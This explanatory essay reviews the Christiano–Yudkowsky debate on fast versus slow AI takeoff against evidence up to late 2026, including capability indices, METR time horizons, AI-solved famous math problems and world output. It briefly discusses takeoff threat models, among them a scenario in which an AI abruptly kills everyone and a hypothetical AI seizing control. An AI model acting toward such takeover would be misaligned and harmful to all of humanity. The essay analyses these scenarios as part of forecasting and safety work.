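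Christiano thought it unlikely that every country would block AI from improving factories, robots, solar panels, semiconductors and mining equipment. If an AI could end the world out of nowhere, he said, other AI products should also start earning $100 billion a year out of nowhere. He conceded that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people refused, for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities, to use it to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds.

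The remaining objection is that self-improvement has no precedent. Humans cannot read their own source code, copy themselves and run experiments on the copies, but an AI might be able to. Christiano wrote that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that this gap might last a month or even an hour, and compared self-improvement to a nuclear pile, where a tiny change can determine whether the reaction dies out or grows. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split further atoms. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the previous one, the reaction shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its original size after 10,000 generations. If the factor is 1.001, the reaction grows about 22,000-fold over the same number of generations.

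Christiano answered that humans are already improving AI, so AI does not have to start a chain reaction alone. He expected that AI would at some point double the overall speed of AI research. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three. He argued that AI should overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, not only when it can double its abilities in ten seconds. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI progress well enough to say when that point had come.

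In the later conversation, Christiano also rejected a sharp threshold for self-improvement. He thought that even GPT-3, after a few years of engineering work, could eventually improve itself without limit, though it might need billions of years on perfectly reliable hardware. A smarter system would get going sooner. Astral Codex Ten likewise called the nuclear comparison confusing, since nothing in AI corresponds to neutrons being lost. It also pointed out that interns can do much of a laboratory's work even when some problems need a brilliant professor, so an AI could plausibly do part of AI research before it could do all of it. This makes a gradual build-up more plausible, but does not guarantee that it will be slow enough for anyone to respond.

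### Trading examples

Much of this argument is over the choice of *reference class*, the set of past cases to compare AGI with. Yudkowsky points to nuclear weapons, the Wright Flyer, AlphaGo and human evolution. Christiano points to the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, chess programs, computers and ships. An Astral Codex Ten essay calls this "reference class tennis" and says that neither side entirely avoided it. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano treated smooth progress as the default and then found a reason to exclude every exception. Yudkowsky also wanted to replace analogies with reasoning about how AI would work, but the essay notes that he kept returning to the chimpanzees. It concludes that the comparison deserves little weight.

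Christiano and Yudkowsky might have settled more by comparing predictions than examples, but they struggled to find predictions on which they differed. Christiano expected AI's value to rise steadily in many industries. He thought Codex, OpenAI's 2021 programming assistant, might quickly reach some income below $10 million a year and then double it every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or made a massive leap in two. Christiano objected that someone who rules out so little in advance cannot later claim that events proved him right. They disagreed most clearly about money. Christiano expected AI to attract trillions of dollars in investment, and probably to earn trillions in revenue, before the most drastic changes, while Yudkowsky said his model more or less ruled this out. Months later they made a bet about the International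 Mathematical Olympiad.

Christiano thought a slow takeoff was more likely, but he put the chance of a fast one at about 30 percent. He gave perhaps 10 to 20 percent to the more extreme scenario Yudkowsky expects, in which the economy grows at a normal rate until an AI abruptly kills everyone.

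## Have trends held as AI became more general?

When Christiano and Yudkowsky debated in 2021, the most general AI systems were language models such as GPT-3. By late 2026 a single model could write large programs, exploit flaws in software and prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. If trends in earlier AI do not constrain more general AI, those five years are a good place to look for a break in the trends.

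### Broad measures of ability

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of dozens of tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The highest score among ordinary language models rose by about 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. The highest score has risen by 14 points a year since then.

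The trend line rose slightly at the change and then became much steeper. In September 2024 the new line stood 4.7 points above the old one, about nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 2026 the old line would have reached about 144, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162, nearly three years ahead at the old rate. That lead built up over many releases. No record-setting model was more than about six weeks of progress above the new line, partly because Epoch AI fitted the line to those same models. The data end in August 2026, before OpenAI's GPT-6.

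The old trend line starts too late to show whether capabilities jumped with GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 126, while a mid-2023 version of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 113. That gap equals about two years of progress at the rate that followed. GPT-4 then led the index for almost a year, the longest lead of any model, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates how long a task can be, in hours of a human expert's time, before a model fails more than half the time. METR earlier estimated that this *time horizon* doubled every seven months. The essay *METR Time Horizons* estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. Growth had not obviously slowed by November 2026, when METR added much longer tasks and still found exponential improvement, according to Newsroom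 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Forecasters who relied on the older trend guessed too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast that Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made in January 2026. The long-run trend implied a time horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra guessed 24. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released ten weeks earlier. METR's 95 percent interval for the 12-hour figure was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because its test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

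Some individual skills have improved less steadily. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear. That jump is far too small to count in AI Impacts' historical survey, but on a measure that doubles every four months, seven months of progress is more than a threefold gain.

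Progress may have sped up again since late 2025. Anthropic let METR's staff study its internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure drops to 1.4 when models from all developers are included.

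Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the full case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos with no lasting change in the pace of progress. In Mowshowitz's view, the unreleased models rule out that explanation.

Most of these tests use tasks whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI warned in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included some tasks that call for judgment. METR staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom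 America reports. The update's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

A forecaster who extended the 2024 trend line would therefore have correctly expected fairly steady progress but badly misjudged its speed. That error is a serious problem for anyone who uses a trend to predict a date, though it doesn't show that trends place no constraint on AGI.

### The olympiad forecasts

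In 2021 Christiano put the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it at 16 percent or more. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that their models had reached that standard by solving five of the six problems.

Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but both men thought the result unlikely. If Yudkowsky's figure was exactly 16 percent, he gave the outcome twice the probability that Christiano did, so someone who had trusted the two equally would now give Yudkowsky's view about a 67 percent chance of being right. That update is too large for the question of how abruptly AGI will arrive, because a person can expect gradual progress and still misjudge how hard olympiad problems are for a machine.

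### Thirty-two famous problems

Mathematics produced a much stronger candidate for a jump in 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of results by AI or by people relying heavily on it. That was more than the total resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four.

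Those 34 years produced at most 31 solutions, or about 0.9 a year. At that rate, 32 solutions would have taken at least 35 years, but they took half a year. That put progress more than 34 years ahead of the earlier rate, which is "substantial" but not "large" by AI Impacts' standards.

It is less clear whether the rise in solved problems is a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense, because that term refers to a single advance. The *Great Eastern* broke the record for ship size by itself, whereas the solved problems came from several models and more than one company. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the largest batch, which OpenAI released on October 6. OpenAI had given a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, 63 percent fully solved and another 27 percent solved in special cases. The typical result took about three hours of ordinary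 computing. Six weeks after the release, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis. The total number of solved problems rose steeply over months, which is a change of rate, and its largest one-day jump reflects when OpenAI chose to publish.

The metric is also odd. Mathematicians care about famous problems, but a list of 100 eventually runs out, and it includes only problems that people have failed to solve. The count could hardly change while AI improved from school arithmetic to the level of a good mathematician, because people had already solved most of the problems AI could solve at that stage.

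Steady gains in ability can produce a surge in the number of famous problems solved. Suppose the difficulty of these problems on Epoch's scale follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. A model 10 points below the middle of the curve could solve about 2 percent of them. If models gained 14 points a year, they would reach the middle less than nine months later and could solve half. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that 32 solutions in six months do not require a sudden leap in ability.

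Other evidence fits this explanation. Weaker results came first. AI won olympiad gold in mid-2025, then solved a run of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which were still its greatest mathematical successes when Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) appeared in August. The Riemann hypothesis states that certain zeros of a function all lie on the centre line of a strip, and OpenAI's October batch included a precursor, a proof that none lie in the outer quarter of that strip. More than 90 percent of the problems OpenAI posed yielded no published result, as one would expect if the models were only beginning to solve problems this hard.

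This helps Christiano's side less than it might seem. Nobody knew where the famous problems fell on the scale, so nobody could have used the index to predict when the wave would come. A precursor that arrives six weeks ahead also gives little time to prepare, which was Yudkowsky's complaint about precursors in general.

The surge has not yet appeared in broader measures. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expected some uses to follow once mathematicians understood the new ideas.

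### World output

World output has not doubled within four years or within one year, the two intervals in Christiano's definition of takeoff. At its recent pace, it takes about 23 years to double. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised American output by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent with the accompanying stock market boom. He called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

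AI companies' revenue has grown much faster. Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) that the leading companies' revenue was accelerating, mainly because of Anthropic, but that the acceleration might fade now that Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI. Christiano predicted rising revenue, but he also expected weaker AI to transform the economy before the most powerful AI arrived.

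That expectation conflicts with forecasts that AGI will arrive soon. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, concluded that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. It gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI alone has made progress there roughly 1.7 times as fast, if overall progress is about 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, as METR guessed.

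Suppose such forecasts are right and world output doubles during 2030. By Christiano's definition, the takeoff would be slow only if output first doubled over the four years from 2026 to 2029. With growth of 3 percent in 2026, output would have to grow by about 25 percent in each of the next three years. If the one-year doubling came in 2029 instead, output would have to grow by about 37 percent in each of 2027 and 2028. Hardly anyone expects such growth, so a person who expects a one-year doubling this early is predicting a fast takeoff, even if every index of AI ability continues its past trend.

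The argument depends on economic output rising soon after AI becomes more capable. If AGI arrives in 2028 but factories, power stations and permits take years, output could double between 2029 and 2032 and only later double within a year. That would be a slow takeoff, even though AGI came early. If an AI seized control in 2028, the takeoff would be fast regardless of output, because the definition also counts equally drastic changes.

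Much therefore depends on what happens once AI does most AI research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation of that research is near, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. Progress had already doubled in speed, mostly because of added AI labour, and a shortage of computing power had not prevented this. Davidson thought this ruled out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but that computing power could still become a bottleneck later.

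### A method unlike language models

Some people make a newer form of the argument that AGI is different in kind. They accept that language models follow trends but think AGI will come from another method, to which those trends do not apply.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, made this case in *Foom & Doom* (2025). He argued that language models get most of their ability from imitating what people have written. Human brains invented language, science and technology with nobody to imitate, so he concluded that a fairly simple and much more powerful way of learning must exist. Researchers' progress towards it could look irrelevant to everyone else until they have a version that does anything impressive. Byrnes guessed that superintelligence might then take no more than 30 person-years of further work.

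Byrnes has since argued that imitation cannot produce *continual learning*, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skill over months and years. Studying a new subject for a year changes a person's brain, but a language model's internal settings stay fixed after training. To imitate that person, the model would have to reconstruct a year's worth of changes from the notes it is given. One objection is that developers now supplement imitation with trial-and-error training on problems with checkable answers. Models learn during this training, but they stop learning when developers release them. Byrnes doubts that developers can turn this kind of training into real continual learning.

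In *New paradigms won't save you*, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued against taking comfort in the idea that AGI needs a new method. He wrote that AI companies have little reason to search for one while enlarging their current systems still works. If that stopped working, they could all start searching at once, with far more researchers and computing power than the field had in the past.

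Alexander's reply weakens the argument that AGI must be far away because it needs a new method. It is a much weaker objection to Byrnes, who expects the new method to arrive abruptly but does not claim that it must be distant. A larger search could find the method sooner without making its effects more gradual. But even if Byrnes is right, trends in language models would still be relevant to when the method is found, because language models already speed up AI research and could help researchers find the method that replaces them.

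In July 2026 Epoch AI introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI improves with experience, and found that current systems struggle. If scores on tests like this stay low while the general index keeps climbing, Byrnes's case gets stronger. It gets weaker if each generation of language models does better on these tests, or if language models take over AI research entirely without a change of method.

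The early history of any rival method would also be informative. On the gradual view, a rival should be visibly worse than language models for years, while attracting growing investment, before it overtakes them. Byrnes expects little such warning, so the absence of a promising rival today does not count against his view.

The mathematical results already count against the strongest claims about what language models cannot do. Leech and colleagues found that only 21 percent of OpenAI's 372 results were counterexamples, and most of the others proved or disproved a general statement. The paper on the zeros of the zeta function introduced a new technique for sifting numbers, though its stated contribution was making two existing methods compatible. That is original work by the ordinary standards of mathematics. But each problem was precisely stated and others could check the proof, whereas a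 researcher looking for a new kind of AI has no precise problem statement and no proof to check.
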